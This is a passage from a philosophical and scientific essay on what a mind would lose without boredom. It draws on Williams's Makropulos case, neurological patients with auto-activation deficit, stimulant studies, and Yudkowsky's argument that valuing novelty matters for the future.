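Pain is sometimes wrong in this way too. A dentist's drill hurts while it is helping the patient, and she accepts an anaesthetic because someone competent is watching for damage. Similarly, the clerk might safely do without boredom if someone else were checking whether her work was worth her time. But she would have to trust that person, and her employer has an interest in keeping her at the desk. Pain relief also makes sense when a patient can do nothing about the cause, and boredom is likewise of little use to someone who cannot leave or change the task.

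### Whether judgement could do the same work

The clerk, who can't be bored, could set an alarm for every hour and ask herself whether to carry on. If her task stopped being worthwhile, she would lose less than an hour before the next check. Checking like this is a poor substitute for pain, because a hand on a hot stove has to move at once and the injury may happen between checks.

Elpidorou considers a related objection, that people benefit from knowing about boredom and how to use it, not from boredom itself. He replies that this severely underestimates how strongly boredom motivates people, and cites the students who gave themselves electric shocks. But strong motivation is not necessarily useful, and the shocks are a poor example of motivation that helps people. Elpidorou himself says that boredom needs guidance from knowledge of oneself and one's possibilities.

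Judgement might be better than boredom at deciding whether to stop, because the clerk can take into account that the fiftieth form may contain an error. But it is worse at prompting her to consider stopping. Her alarm only rings as often as she set it, and only for activities she thought of in advance. Few people set an alarm to remind them to reconsider a long conversation or a career. Even after the clerk decides to stop, she may not do so, just as people sometimes keep scrolling for twenty minutes after deciding to go to bed.

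Boredom may also be harder to change by argument than beliefs are. An employer can persuade the clerk that the forms are important, or she can persuade herself, and she may still find that she has read the same line three times. So boredom could act as a check on the reasons she gives herself, though not an independent one, because what people believe about a task affects how bored they are, as Westgate and Wilson found with charity donations.

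Judgement alone may also fall short because valuing something involves more than thinking it good. In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, Mitchell-Yellin describes valuing as a set of connected dispositions to think something good, respond to it emotionally, see reasons to respond to it, and feel moved to protect or promote it. The clerk who judges without discomfort may sincerely call her town history worthwhile, yet feel nothing as she spends months on other things. On Mitchell-Yellin's description, she values it less fully than someone who minds. But she might still enjoy the archive when she gets there, or be sad if a flood destroyed it, so losing boredom would take away only part of her emotional response.

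Judgement might still replace boredom in a mind designed for it, such as a program that calculates when to move on. The case for boredom is stronger for people, who forget to ask whether to move on and don't always act on the answer. That case also rests mostly on an analogy with pain, because Elpidorou can point to people who can't feel pain but doesn't describe any who can't be bored.

### Williams on boredom as a kind of perception

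Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, treated boredom as close to perception in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). In the Karel Čapek play that gives the paper its title, Elina Makropulos's father tests an elixir of life on her, and she stays physically 42 for three hundred years. By then she is bored, cold and indifferent, because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams argues that any human being who lived long enough would end up like her.

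His argument relies on *categorical desires*, which give a person a reason to go on living. Other desires are conditional on being alive anyway. The clerk wants lunch if she is alive at noon, but she doesn't want to stay alive until noon for the sake of lunch. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of wanting to wear youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. The clerk's wish to finish her town history is categorical if she wants to stay alive to finish it.

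Williams argues that people must have desires of this kind because a person can consider suicide rationally and decide against it. The desire that decides her against it can't depend on the assumption that she will be alive. Usually she has a network of such desires, and her life would lose its meaning only if she lost most or all of them.

Categorical desires also make up a person's character, and the argument needs this step. Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, set it out as a dilemma:

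- If the immortal's character stays the same, she will eventually satisfy all her categorical desires and have nothing left to live for.
- If her character keeps changing, she will always have something new to want, but she has no reason now to look forward to that life, because it is not connected to anything she cares about.

She might escape this by changing gradually, so that each stage makes sense from the one before. Tanyi and Karlander answer with another of Williams's ideas, that a person of a given character cannot bring herself to do certain things. This would limit how much she could change, even gradually. They admit that it is unclear how rigid these limits are, which leaves a sizeable gap in the argument.

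Gorman instead explains the limit by who a person is and what she has already done. Even if the world contains infinitely many things to do, she can take a real interest in only some of them. Taking up Japanese just to keep boredom away would not help much, because she would care about it only the way a passenger cares about finding her seat on a plane.

Williams says that the boredom of someone in this position is a reaction "almost perceptual in character" to her poor relation to her surroundings, not just a tiresome side effect. Beglin, in *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something*, stresses the word "relation". A patient with a dead phone who is waiting for an appointment is bored because there is nothing to do. Makropulos is bored because she cannot connect with any of the many things worth doing in her world, so her boredom is a response to something about her as well as to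 the world.

If boredom is like perception, a person can be wrong not to feel it. Williams accepts that boredom is sometimes a sign that someone hasn't noticed or appreciated enough, but he says that "not being bored can be a sign of not noticing" too. He imagines making an immortal man content at every moment by removing whatever in his consciousness would remind him of other times, interests and possibilities. This would make the man feel better without making his life richer, and he would know less about his life.

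In Tanyi and Karlander's reading, boredom is evidence that the immortal's life is impoverished but doesn't make it impoverished. They also note that perceptions can be correct or incorrect, which suggests that Williams thinks an immortal might have reason to be bored even when she isn't.

This is a good argument against making people content by hiding things from them. It applies to the forgetful clerk and to the one who has lost track of what her work is worth, since both are content only because they are unaware of something. It doesn't apply to the clerk who judges without discomfort, because she can list all the other things she might be doing. Nobody has narrowed her awareness, even if she is slow to act on it.

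The absorbed clerk is the difficult case for Williams. If boredom is a reaction to a poor relation between a person and her surroundings, making the forms fascinating might have improved the relation and not just removed the reaction. One way to find out would be to remind her of what Williams's man has lost, by showing her how many forms she has checked, taking her to the archive, and reading her the plan of the book she meant to write. If she understood this and went happily back to the forms, her contentment would not depend on ignorance. But whatever made the forms fascinating may also have stopped the reminders from mattering to her, so there would still be some doubt about whether the relation had improved.

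### How often the perception is correct

The loss is also smaller if boredom is usually mistaken. In Gorman's account, a person stays interested in something as long as it has aspects she can care about and ways of engaging with them that she hasn't used up. Gorman calls these aspects "care-qualities" and distinguishes four kinds of boredom:

| | Passing | Insurmountable |
|---|---|---|
| With one thing | Tiring of a television series after four episodes, then enjoying it again later | Losing interest in coin collecting for good after many years |
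| With everything | A day on which nothing appeals | Having exhausted everything one could ever care about |

The immortal is insurmountably bored with everything, and she is right that nothing is left for her. A mathematician who has had enough after seven hours feels only a passing boredom, and she has not exhausted mathematics. Doing the same thing for so long has temporarily narrowed what she can respond to, and by the next morning the subject is interesting again.

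So if boredom is a perception that nothing is left to care about, everyday boredom is usually mistaken. A mind that lost it would lose many false alarms, along with a few true ones about hobbies and jobs that really are finished. A defender of boredom could reply that the mathematician is right about the next hour, even if she is wrong about mathematics. That seems fair, but it makes ordinary boredom mostly a guide to when to take a break, and a much less reliable guide to whether a life has become impoverished, which is what Williams wanted it to detect.

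### What the replies to Williams leave standing

Most of Williams's critics deny that an immortal life would have to become boring. They could be right even if a mind that could no longer be bored would lose something important.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer argues that some pleasures are repeatable, so a person could enjoy them forever. He and Mitchell-Yellin mention food, music, sex and mathematics. Gorman objects that people get bored when something stops being interesting, not when it stops being pleasant, so these activities would also have to stay varied. Tanyi and Karlander add that a promise of future pleasure doesn't connect an immortal person's future life with her present character.

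Fischer's reply is relevant to removing boredom because it suggests that repetition is not always a defect. Someone who enjoys her thousandth cup of coffee as much as her first isn't failing to notice anything. But Fischer also expects people to space these pleasures out. Fullness helps them do this with food. With music, boredom probably makes a listener put on something else, and a listener who could not be bored might play one song until she had no time for any other.

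Fischer also asks why Williams requires an immortal life to contain something that makes boredom unthinkable, when mortal lives are worth living despite spells of boredom. Gorman replies that Williams is worried about running out of projects altogether, not about occasional boredom. This reply rescues Williams's argument about immortality, but Fischer's observation is still useful because if spells of boredom do little harm to a life, we also gain less by getting rid of them.

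In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) distinguish situational boredom from habitual boredom. Tanyi and Karlander explain situational boredom as tedium with particular repeated experiences, and habitual boredom as disaffection with life as a whole. The withdrawal and alienation that Williams describes belong to habitual boredom. Repeating the same experiences produces situational boredom, but Bortolotti and Nagasawa argue that this need not lead to habitual boredom. An immortal could therefore be tired of many things without finding her life meaningless.

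Tanyi and Karlander are not persuaded, because situational boredom is unpleasant too and so still counts against living forever if nothing counts in favour of it. It also remains unclear whether a person's life has meaning once she has achieved everything she wanted, or can only achieve the same things again, like Sisyphus, and the way her boredom feels doesn't settle that question.

The distinction is more helpful for the question of removing boredom. The clerk's boredom with her forms may mean only that she needs a different task. If a change removed only this boredom, she could still notice if her whole life had become dull. But the change might also make her life more likely to become dull. One reason tedium doesn't usually spread to the rest of life may be that people act on it early, by changing jobs or dropping a hobby. Bortolotti and Nagasawa's argument doesn't show what would happen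 to someone who never felt that early boredom.

Tanyi and Karlander's own answer to Williams is curiosity. The desire for knowledge has no conceivable end, because people develop the tools for understanding new things as they learn. Tanyi and Karlander prefer what they call observational curiosity, an interest in how events will turn out, to a greedy pursuit of facts that might crowd out the rest of a person's character. Curiosity could also do some of what boredom does, since a curious clerk would look up from her forms when something odd happened in the street. But it would not help her if the forms themselves kept her curious, because a person can work on a pointless puzzle for years just to find out how it ends.

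Beglin doubts that boredom is inevitable for immortals, but he thinks they would lose something that mortals get from having limited time. When mortals commit themselves to one person or project, they pass over others. An immortal could commit herself to everything in turn, and each commitment might then matter less, much as a friend would feel less special on learning that she was one of six hundred close friends. He uses this to explain why Williams thought that being reminded of other possibilities would make an immortal discontented. Beglin's argument gives mortals a reason to hesitate over living forever, but the loss would come from unlimited time, whether or not the person could be bored.

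Gorman argues that some people might enjoy living forever because of unusual features of their psychology. One person might always want to paint her best picture yet, a desire that comes back each time she satisfies it. Another might want to do one good deed a day, and there would always be different ones to do. A musician who only wanted to master every instrument would do less well, since a trumpet with a slightly longer bell is hardly a new challenge. Someone might also forget the piano over a thousand years and take it up again with fresh interest, but only if she didn't find it futile to repeat something she had probably exhausted before.

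Gorman's painter is never bored, but she is capable of boredom. She is more like a healthy person who has never broken a bone than a person who cannot feel pain. If her pictures stopped improving and became repetitive, she would get bored and could look for something else. So her case counts against the claim that immortality must be boring, but it doesn't support the idea that she could do without the capacity for boredom.

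In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman argues that nobody is in a good position to know whether she has the traits she would need to stay engaged in an endless life. The earlier article gives an endless engaged life a value of plus infinity, an endless bored one minus infinity, and a mortal life 100. If a person has any chance of each endless outcome, the expected value of living forever is undefined, because plus infinity and minus infinity cannot be added together. Gorman therefore recommends caution, and suggests that the only sure way to find out whether one has the traits would be to live far longer than anyone has. A person who could be bored would presumably find out at some point, but someone who couldn't might paint the same picture for ten thousand years without learning that she had run out of ideas.

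## People who seldom or never feel bored

No one is known to have lost the capacity for boredom and nothing else. The closest cases are people with injuries deep in the brain who can do nothing all day without seeming to mind. They have lost much more than boredom, so they can't show directly what the clerk would be like without it. But neurologists have followed some of them for years and tested others in experiments, and this work gives some idea of which parts of boredom are missing.

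### Doing nothing without minding

In 1981, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described such a patient, an active businessman who did almost nothing all day after a wasp sting led to brain damage. Later he would buy a newspaper, read it quickly and watch television, but he did little else on his own. He could still play bridge at a high level if somebody got him started. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) gives the condition that name because these patients can think and act almost normally when prompted, but rarely start by themselves. Neurologists also call it psychic akinesia or athymhormia.

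Bernard Baars's review *Empty mind* (2002) quotes more of their cases. One man stayed in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth and explained that he was waiting for a light. Another spent 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move.

The injuries are often small and usually affect both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start and control actions. Strokes, carbon monoxide and lack of oxygen can cause such injuries. Some patients keep their intelligence, including the three described in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984).

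*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) gives the fullest account of a single patient. He was a 60-year-old professor who used to start work as early as three in the morning and loved gardening, reading and good food. Within a few weeks he lost interest in all of it, and scans showed several tiny strokes. He still did some of his teaching and went to board meetings, where he never spoke on his own initiative. "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he said. At his appointments he sat silent and motionless until the neurologist asked him something. When asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always answered "nothing". Doctors followed him for more than seven years, and he stayed like this throughout.

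### Whether anyone asked them about boredom

Laplane and Dubois write that the businessman "was not bored by his condition, but it surprised him". The words are theirs, although the sentence reads like his own report. A person can also be untroubled by an illness and still be bored on an empty afternoon.

Habib writes that the professor "never seemed bored or anxious", which is a doctor's impression. He quotes the professor on his energy, appetite and thoughts, but not on boredom. *Drowning Mr. M*, a 2005 Scientific American article, describes a man with two brain tumours who spent whole days in bed and "felt neither boredom nor impatience". The article gives no source for this. By the mid-1990s, neurologists had seen about a dozen similar patients and described them as able to do nothing for hours without feeling bored.

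These patients also say almost nothing unprompted, so the absence of complaints about boredom is weak evidence that they don't feel it. The professor never started a conversation with his neurologist in seven years. If he had been bored all that time, he might not have mentioned it.

Their behaviour is more convincing. A bored person left in silence in a doctor's office would probably fidget, look around or ask when the appointment would begin. Being ill with little to do doesn't usually prevent boredom. *High state boredom vastly affects psychiatric inpatients and predicts their treatment duration* reports raised boredom in several groups of psychiatric patients, including people with depression. Gurrieri and colleagues add that patients on closed wards are more bored than those on open ones. So although nobody asked the professor, he probably wasn't bored.

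### The feeling and the push

The simplest explanation is that the professor, like the clerk's apathetic colleague, no longer wanted to be engaged. In *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, Levy and Dubois (2006) classify auto-activation deficit as the most severe form of apathy and distinguish it from apathy caused by trouble with planning. But some patients seem to feel that something is wrong and still do nothing about it.

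Habib retells the case of a young woman from Corsica with carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning to rest, and found her in the same place after sunset. On another day they left her under an umbrella on the beach, and she was badly burned because she didn't move when the sun did. *Drowning Mr. M* tells what seems to be the same beach story and adds that she felt the heat. Mr. M once stopped swimming in his pool and sank to the bottom. He realised he was drowning and knew a few kicks would save him, but he couldn't bring himself to kick until he saw his daughter diving in.

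If she did feel the heat, she had the pain signal, but it didn't make her move. Boredom could fail in the same way, leaving a patient bored but still sitting on the bench. The accounts suggest that these patients not only fail to act but also don't feel bored, though for the reasons above it is hard to be sure.

*Disconnecting force from money* describes an experiment on the gap between caring and acting. Thirteen patients with the condition squeezed a hand grip. In one task, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, the amount of money at stake varied, and squeezing harder won them more of it. The researchers compared the patients with thirteen people with Parkinson's disease, who often have milder apathy.

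People with auto-activation deficit and people with Parkinson's could both squeeze harder or softer on instruction, and both sweated differently depending on how much money was at stake. But only those with Parkinson's squeezed harder for a large sum than for a small one. This fits Habib's theory that the injury in auto-activation deficit cuts a connection between emotion and action. Sweating is a crude measure of caring, though, because a person can react to a large sum without wanting it much.

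Laplane instead thought that the basal ganglia keep the front of the brain generally active, and that it becomes underactive after the injury. Habib objects that a travelling salesman with damage to the thalamus, which belongs to the same circuit, recovered his memory and reasoning within a year but stayed just as passive. He lay in bed until somebody told him to get up, and went back to bed or to an armchair once he was dressed. His lack of drive therefore can't have been due only to a general loss of mental ability.

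If Habib is right, a patient might see that the afternoon is empty without being moved by it. On Laplane's view, the patient may not be thinking about the afternoon at all. A person whose mind is blank can't compare what she is doing with anything else, so she has no reason to be dissatisfied with it. Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013), in *Sleep and dream mentations in auto-activation deficit*, note that only some patients have this empty mind. Neurologists could therefore compare patients with and without it. If those who still have thoughts of their own also get bored, the blankness probably prevents boredom in the others.

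### Staying with what already pays

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a man, KD, who had two strokes in the basal ganglia at about 40. He had been outgoing, but after the strokes he told his doctors that his friends thought he had become boring. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He loved music, but when he moved flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day sitting at home until his flatmates came back and cooked.

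KD wasn't depressed according to three standard scales, and his IQ was normal. Masud Husain, one of the neurologists who studied him, writes in The Guardian Weekly about a patient called David who had also lost interest in everything after two tiny strokes and was "quite happy". The descriptions are so alike that David may well be KD, and they shouldn't count as two cases.

In one experiment, KD watched a red light turn amber and then green, and had to move his eyes to a target once it was green. The sooner he moved them after the change, the more he earned:

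reward in pence = 150 × e^(−t/100)

Here t is the time in milliseconds since the light turned green. People need about 200 ms to start an eye movement. If they wait until they see green, they typically move at about 280 ms and earn 9p. If they guess when the light will change and set off while it is still amber, they can move at about 60 ms and earn roughly 80p, but they are fined 10p if they guess too soon.

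Nineteen healthy men moved early on 42 percent of turns, and half of these guesses succeeded. They moved early more often as they learned, rising from about 31 percent of their first hundred turns to 45 percent of their third hundred. KD moved early on 8 percent of turns, with no increase by the end of 500 turns. He earned 14p a turn, compared with their 18p.

KD kept taking a small, safe reward and hardly tried the alternative that paid better. This is exploitation without exploration, roughly what the functional theory predicts for someone who lacks boredom. But Adam and colleagues attribute it to a weak response to reward, and results from a second task support their explanation. Healthy people moved their eyes slightly faster towards the side that paid, taking 206 milliseconds compared with 219 for the other side. KD took about 235 whichever side paid. If a larger reward hardly matters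 to him, he has little reason to look for one, whether or not he can be bored.

An hour after a single dose of levodopa, a drug that the brain turns into the chemical messenger dopamine, KD did the traffic light task again. This time his early moves rose from 14 percent to 43 percent over the session. He guessed right about four times as often as he guessed too soon, so he wasn't simply being reckless. Six healthy people who repeated the task without the drug hardly changed, but they had already learned to go early, so comparing KD with them doesn't rule out that he only needed more practice. Longer treatment with a related drug made him more motivated and sociable.

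The professor had similar trouble with a card-sorting test in which people have to discover the rule by trial and error. He hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts, even though his memory and concentration were normal. Apathetic people with a different illness, frontotemporal dementia, also explore less. In *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, researchers stocked a room with each person's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. They still explored it less than expected, so more attractive alternatives were not enough to get them to look.

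### Recovery, and damage to other abilities

A patient who recovers could say more about boredom than one who doesn't, because he can compare his states before and after recovery. In *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) followed LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. At first he spoke and acted only when prompted. When asked, he said his mind was completely empty and he had no feelings, though he thought he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. Levodopa didn't help him, so KD's response to it may not be typical.

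Three years later, LD was choosing films to watch and going shopping. He said he had more thoughts and emotions and was dreaming again. His scores for indifference and lack of drive had improved by about three quarters, but he still had great difficulty planning anything complicated. If neurologists asked a patient like LD about boredom every few months, they could learn whether it returns before or after he starts doing things on his own. If it returned first, that would be good evidence that boredom helps people start doing things on their own.

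LD also had problems with memory, speech and movement, which is common. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who lost the ability to start things, had trouble planning, and confabulated, meaning produced false memories without intending to deceive. Even the professor, one of the clearest cases, lost his appetite and emotional expression along with any boredom. We can't blame his inactivity on the loss of boredom, because a man who wants nothing would sit still anyway.

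### Amnesia and repeated tasks

Severe amnesia removes the memory of having done something before. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no new memories of events. In *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, Scoville and Milner (1957) relay his mother's account that he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day and kept rereading the same magazines without finding them familiar. He later worked at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames for display.

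Forgetting probably made the magazines easier to enjoy again, because a magazine he had forgotten was new to him. It doesn't explain the lighters as easily, because a person can notice that a task is dull without remembering the day before. H.M. could keep things in mind for as long as he paid attention to them. If a task was too easy or served no purpose he cared about, he could have been bored within a minute, and Westgate and Wilson's model would predict that he was.

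His calm is also hard to interpret. The surgeon removed most of the amygdala, which is important for emotion, and later tests suggested that H.M. was poor at noticing or reporting hunger and pain. He may have put up with repetition because he forgot it, because it didn't upset him, or because he couldn't tell that it did. A better test would use people with amnesia whose emotions are intact. Researchers could give them the same dull task every day for a week and ask at the start and end of each session how bored they are. If forgetting protects them, their boredom should rise during each session and return to its starting level by the next day.

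H.M. did get better at some skills, such as tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. So a clerk with his kind of amnesia might check forms faster each week while believing she had just started the job.

### Stimulants and dull work

Stimulants can make a person more interested in a task that would otherwise bore her, which is close to the opposite of auto-activation deficit. In the late 1930s the psychologist Joseph Barmack gave people benzedrine, a form of amphetamine, before repetitive work (15 mg in one experiment), and they reported less boredom. But stimulants also keep people awake, and Barmack thought boredom was partly the body moving towards sleep. Some of the people who reported less boredom may just have been less drowsy.

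Volkow and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence That Methylphenidate Enhances the Saliency of a Mathematical Task*, gave sixteen healthy adults either a placebo or 20 mg of methylphenidate (Ritalin). The adults either did arithmetic for money or passively looked at cards for no money. On the drug, they found the arithmetic more interesting and motivating, and brain scans showed a rise in dopamine. The more their dopamine rose, the more interesting they found the task. Dopamine did not rise noticeably when they looked at cards on the drug or did arithmetic on the placebo.

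The drug seems to have strengthened people's response to a task that already had some appeal, rather than making everything absorbing. But the arithmetic, unlike the cards, took effort and paid money, and either could explain the difference. Interest also doesn't guarantee good work. A clerk on methylphenidate might enjoy her forms more and check more of them but still miss the same errors, or she might become so interested in one form that she neglects the rest.

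A drug that raised dopamine made KD less content with a safe, small reward, whereas in Volkow's study a rise in dopamine went with more interest in the task. Both results make sense if dopamine makes rewards matter more to a person. It would then make her more absorbed in work that offers some reward, and more restless when nothing around her does. So a stimulant might relieve the clerk's boredom at her desk and make it worse on an empty Sunday.

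### People who are rarely bored

Plenty of healthy people are seldom bored. In the survey by Chin and colleagues, about 63 percent of people reported boredom at least once in roughly ten days, so more than a third reported none. Ten days is a short time, and some of those people were probably busy, but the survey shows that a person can live an ordinary life for a while without boredom.

Low scorers on the Boredom Proneness Scale tend to have fewer of the problems already described, such as gambling and poor self-control. Gurrieri and colleagues review a brain-scanning study that linked boredom proneness to procrastination, and to less grey matter in the precuneus, a region active when people think about themselves. Low scorers therefore probably procrastinate less. These links, like those with gambling, are only correlations.

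There is little sign that people who score low on boredom proneness get stuck in worthless activities more often than others, as one might expect if boredom were needed to make people leave. But a low score doesn't mean that a person can't be bored. She may feel boredom early, change what she is doing within a minute, and forget the boredom. She may have chosen work that suits her, or be good at finding something of interest in a queue. In Bench and Lench's first picture experiment, boredom proneness made no difference to who switched, which suggests that low scorers still respond to boredom when they feel it.

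Low scorers may be like Gorman's painter, who is never bored but still could be. To find out, researchers would have to give them a task that they can't easily make interesting, such as filling out identical forms for an hour, and let them leave whenever they like. Some of the forms should be useful and the rest plainly useless. If low scorers leave the useless forms as promptly as other people do and say they were bored, their capacity for boredom is intact. If they leave promptly without being bored, something other than boredom is prompting them to stop. If they stay to the end, they are losing time to useless work, which the questionnaires don't measure.

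## Whether novelty is a means or an end in itself

A clerk who spends the afternoon on useless forms loses whatever she could have done instead. If novelty is worth having for its own sake, she may lose something even if she had nothing better to do. A mind that cannot be bored can give up novelty once it has found the best thing to do, provided novelty is only a means. But if novelty is an end, a life of endless repetition lacks something, however pleasant or productive it is.

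Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, thinks novelty is an end in itself. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness at the top of a short list of important human qualities, and says that losing any one of the three would destroy most of the future's expected value. By "boredom" he mostly means a lasting preference for new things over repeated ones, not the unpleasant feeling of being bored. A person could have one without the other, so "preference for novelty" is a clearer name for what he defends.

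### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument has four premises:

- Evolution gave humans boredom because it made them explore.
- People now want novelty for its own sake, whether or not it leads to anything else.
- An efficient agent with a simple goal would explore only while exploring helped it reach that goal.
- A future that repeated one experience forever would be worth very little, even if the experience was excellent.

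Yudkowsky concludes that not every intelligent mind will develop a preference for novelty on its own. People who want a varied future therefore have to make sure the minds shaping it share that preference.

Nobody has established the evolutionary premise, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because people could value novelty even if boredom began as a by-product.

Yudkowsky thinks people explore without caring whether it is useful. He compares this to sex, which evolution favoured because it produces children. People want sex for other reasons, and they enjoy it even when they use birth control.

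This leaves out a third possibility, that people want novelty because repetition feels bad. The clerk might go down to the archive only to relieve her boredom. Suppose someone offered her a pill that would make the forms permanently bearable. If she took it and gladly gave up the archive, she only wanted relief, but if she refused because all her days would be alike, she values variety itself. The experiments on boredom don't settle this, since the people who chose varied pictures or gave up pay to leave a predictable game may just have been escaping a bad feeling.

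Yudkowsky illustrates the premise about efficient agents with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would spend some of its resources looking for better methods and the rest using the best method it had found so far. As improvements became harder to find, it would search less and make more paperclips, each in the same way.

The last premise is a value judgement. In "Value is Fragile", an essay from the same month, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. He expects readers to find this future nearly worthless. Most probably do, but one commenter on the earlier essay saw no reason not to become "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel nothing but pleasure, once people had met their other moral obligations. Yudkowsky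 can reply that most humans want something else, but it's hard to see what would show that the commenter is mistaken.

### Which repetition should be boring

People repeat most of what they do, and Yudkowsky doesn't want them to get bored with all of it. He distinguishes three levels:

| Level | Examples | Should repetition be boring? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Breathing, cell division | No. Nobody can avoid repeating these, and everything else depends on them |
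| Middle | Playing the same level of a video game | Yes |
| High | Thinking, learning from evidence, caring about other minds | No. These leave room for endless variety and are part of who a person is |

At the middle level, something counts as new if it offers something to learn beyond earlier insights. Changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't make a game level new. By this standard, the clerk should get bored with her forms but not with breathing or being honest.

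Deciding which level an activity belongs to is harder. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game because the positions are always different. Then it becomes able to watch its own program, and sees the same routine rating positions, sorting the possible moves and starting again. Now every game looks the same to it. He doesn't expect this to happen to people, and says that understanding how learning works hasn't made him tired of learning. But the example shows that whether a mind is repeating itself depends partly on how one describes what it does. The clerk's work, for instance, can be described as filling in the same boxes again or as helping another family get paid.

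Yudkowsky accepts a version of this point. Aliens who counted a new shade of pixel as a new experience would seem to us to be doing the same thing forever. Aliens with stricter standards might look at one day in one human life and find nothing new in the rest of us. He judges both by the human standard of sameness and doesn't claim that all minds must share it.

Some commenters proposed a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with anything that serves as a means to a goal. Players don't tire of making Mario jump, because jumping gets him to the next platform. The rule would cover breathing and thinking, but it fails for the clerk, whose forms bore her even though they earn her a wage. Yudkowsky's rule handles her case better, because she has nothing left to learn from the forms. But he offers it as an account of how boredom should work in the long run, and he expects human boredom to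 actually respond to cruder things, such as predictability and effort.

### How long exploring pays

An example shows why an efficient agent would stop exploring. A known option gives 5 points every time. An untried option has a 0.2 chance of being one that always gives 10 points and a 0.8 chance of being one that always gives 0. A single trial reveals which it is, and from then on the agent repeats the better option.

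With *n* choices remaining, the known option brings 5*n* points. The trial itself brings 2 points on average (0.2 × 10). Each later choice brings an average of 6, because the agent gets 10 if the trial went well and goes back to 5 if it didn't (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5). So the expected total with a trial is:

2 + 6(*n* − 1) = 6*n* − 4

This is more than 5*n* only if *n* is greater than 4.

| Choices remaining | Total from the known option | Expected total with a trial |
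|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 26 |
| 20 | 100 | 116 |
| 100 | 500 | 596 |

The trial loses 3 points on average and gains 1 for every choice after it, so the agent needs more than three later choices to come out ahead. With 100 choices remaining, it explores once and then picks the better option 99 times. Unlike a berry bush in Charnov's theorem, neither option becomes depleted, so the agent never has a reason to switch again.

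Adding more options delays the repetition without preventing it. If there were plenty of untried options with the same odds, and plenty of time, the agent would try five on average before finding one that yielded 10. Then it would stop searching, because nothing could yield more. A real agent might not know the highest possible payoff, and one reader of Yudkowsky asked whether a machine could ever be sure it had found the best moment to repeat. Perhaps it couldn't, but it only has to expect that further searching would lose more than it gained.

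Exploration stays worthwhile when the world keeps changing. Suppose the second option changes at random after every 20 choices, each time with the same 0.2 chance of paying 10 until the next change. An agent that knows this should try the second option at the start of each round of 20. Over 1,000 choices, it makes 50 trials and expects 5,800 points, compared with 5,000 if it never tries the second option. If the option changed every four choices or fewer, trying it would not be worthwhile, because the agent would have too little time to use what it learned.

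Even in the world that rewards exploring, the agent spends 19 out of 20 choices on something it already knows about. How much it explores depends on how fast the world changes, and nothing guarantees that this would be enough for a life that humans would find worthwhile.

### People who happily repeat what works

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that ordinary people share Yudkowsky's idea of what is boring. Quite a few seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. When they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two years, he thinks they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

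If he is right, novelty is a means for these people after all. Other commenters replied that he was overlooking the variety in their daily lives. A successful salesman may seem to do the same thing for thirty years, but he doesn't eat the same dinner every night or see the same film every time he goes to the cinema. People may also learn without thinking of it as learning, as when a footballer practises his kicks.

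These replies are plausible, but they can easily go too far. One commenter mentioned people who play *Mario Kart*, a racing game, thousands of times. Another suggested that such players notice finer details each time, and said he found new things whenever he rewatched *King Kong*. A third objected that if watching the same film again counts as novelty, we need another word. This objection is a good one, because if every repetition contains some hidden novelty, then people who enjoy repetition can never count as evidence against Yudkowsky, and the paperclip maximiser isn't repeating itself either, since no two pieces of wire are exactly alike.

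Hanson's status explanation doesn't easily account for the picture experiments described earlier. People preferred the button that showed more varied pictures, even though pressing it gained them no status. But those sessions were short, and a preference over a few dozen turns may be weak evidence of how somebody wants to spend thirty years.

Interest also comes back with time. One commenter noted that eating strawberries every six months may stay about as enjoyable, which fits Gorman's view that most boredom is temporary. A person could then rotate among a few dozen pleasures and never need a new one. That life would be repetitive by Yudkowsky's standard, because she would learn almost nothing, but many people would be glad to have it.

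Hanson's objection seriously weakens the claim that humans in general want a steady supply of new insights, but it does much less to weaken the claim that a single moment on repeat would be a terrible future. This is because his contented winners still have variety in their lives, including weekends, children and changes in the weather, and even the *Mario Kart* player races against different people.

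### Whether every good optimiser gets bored

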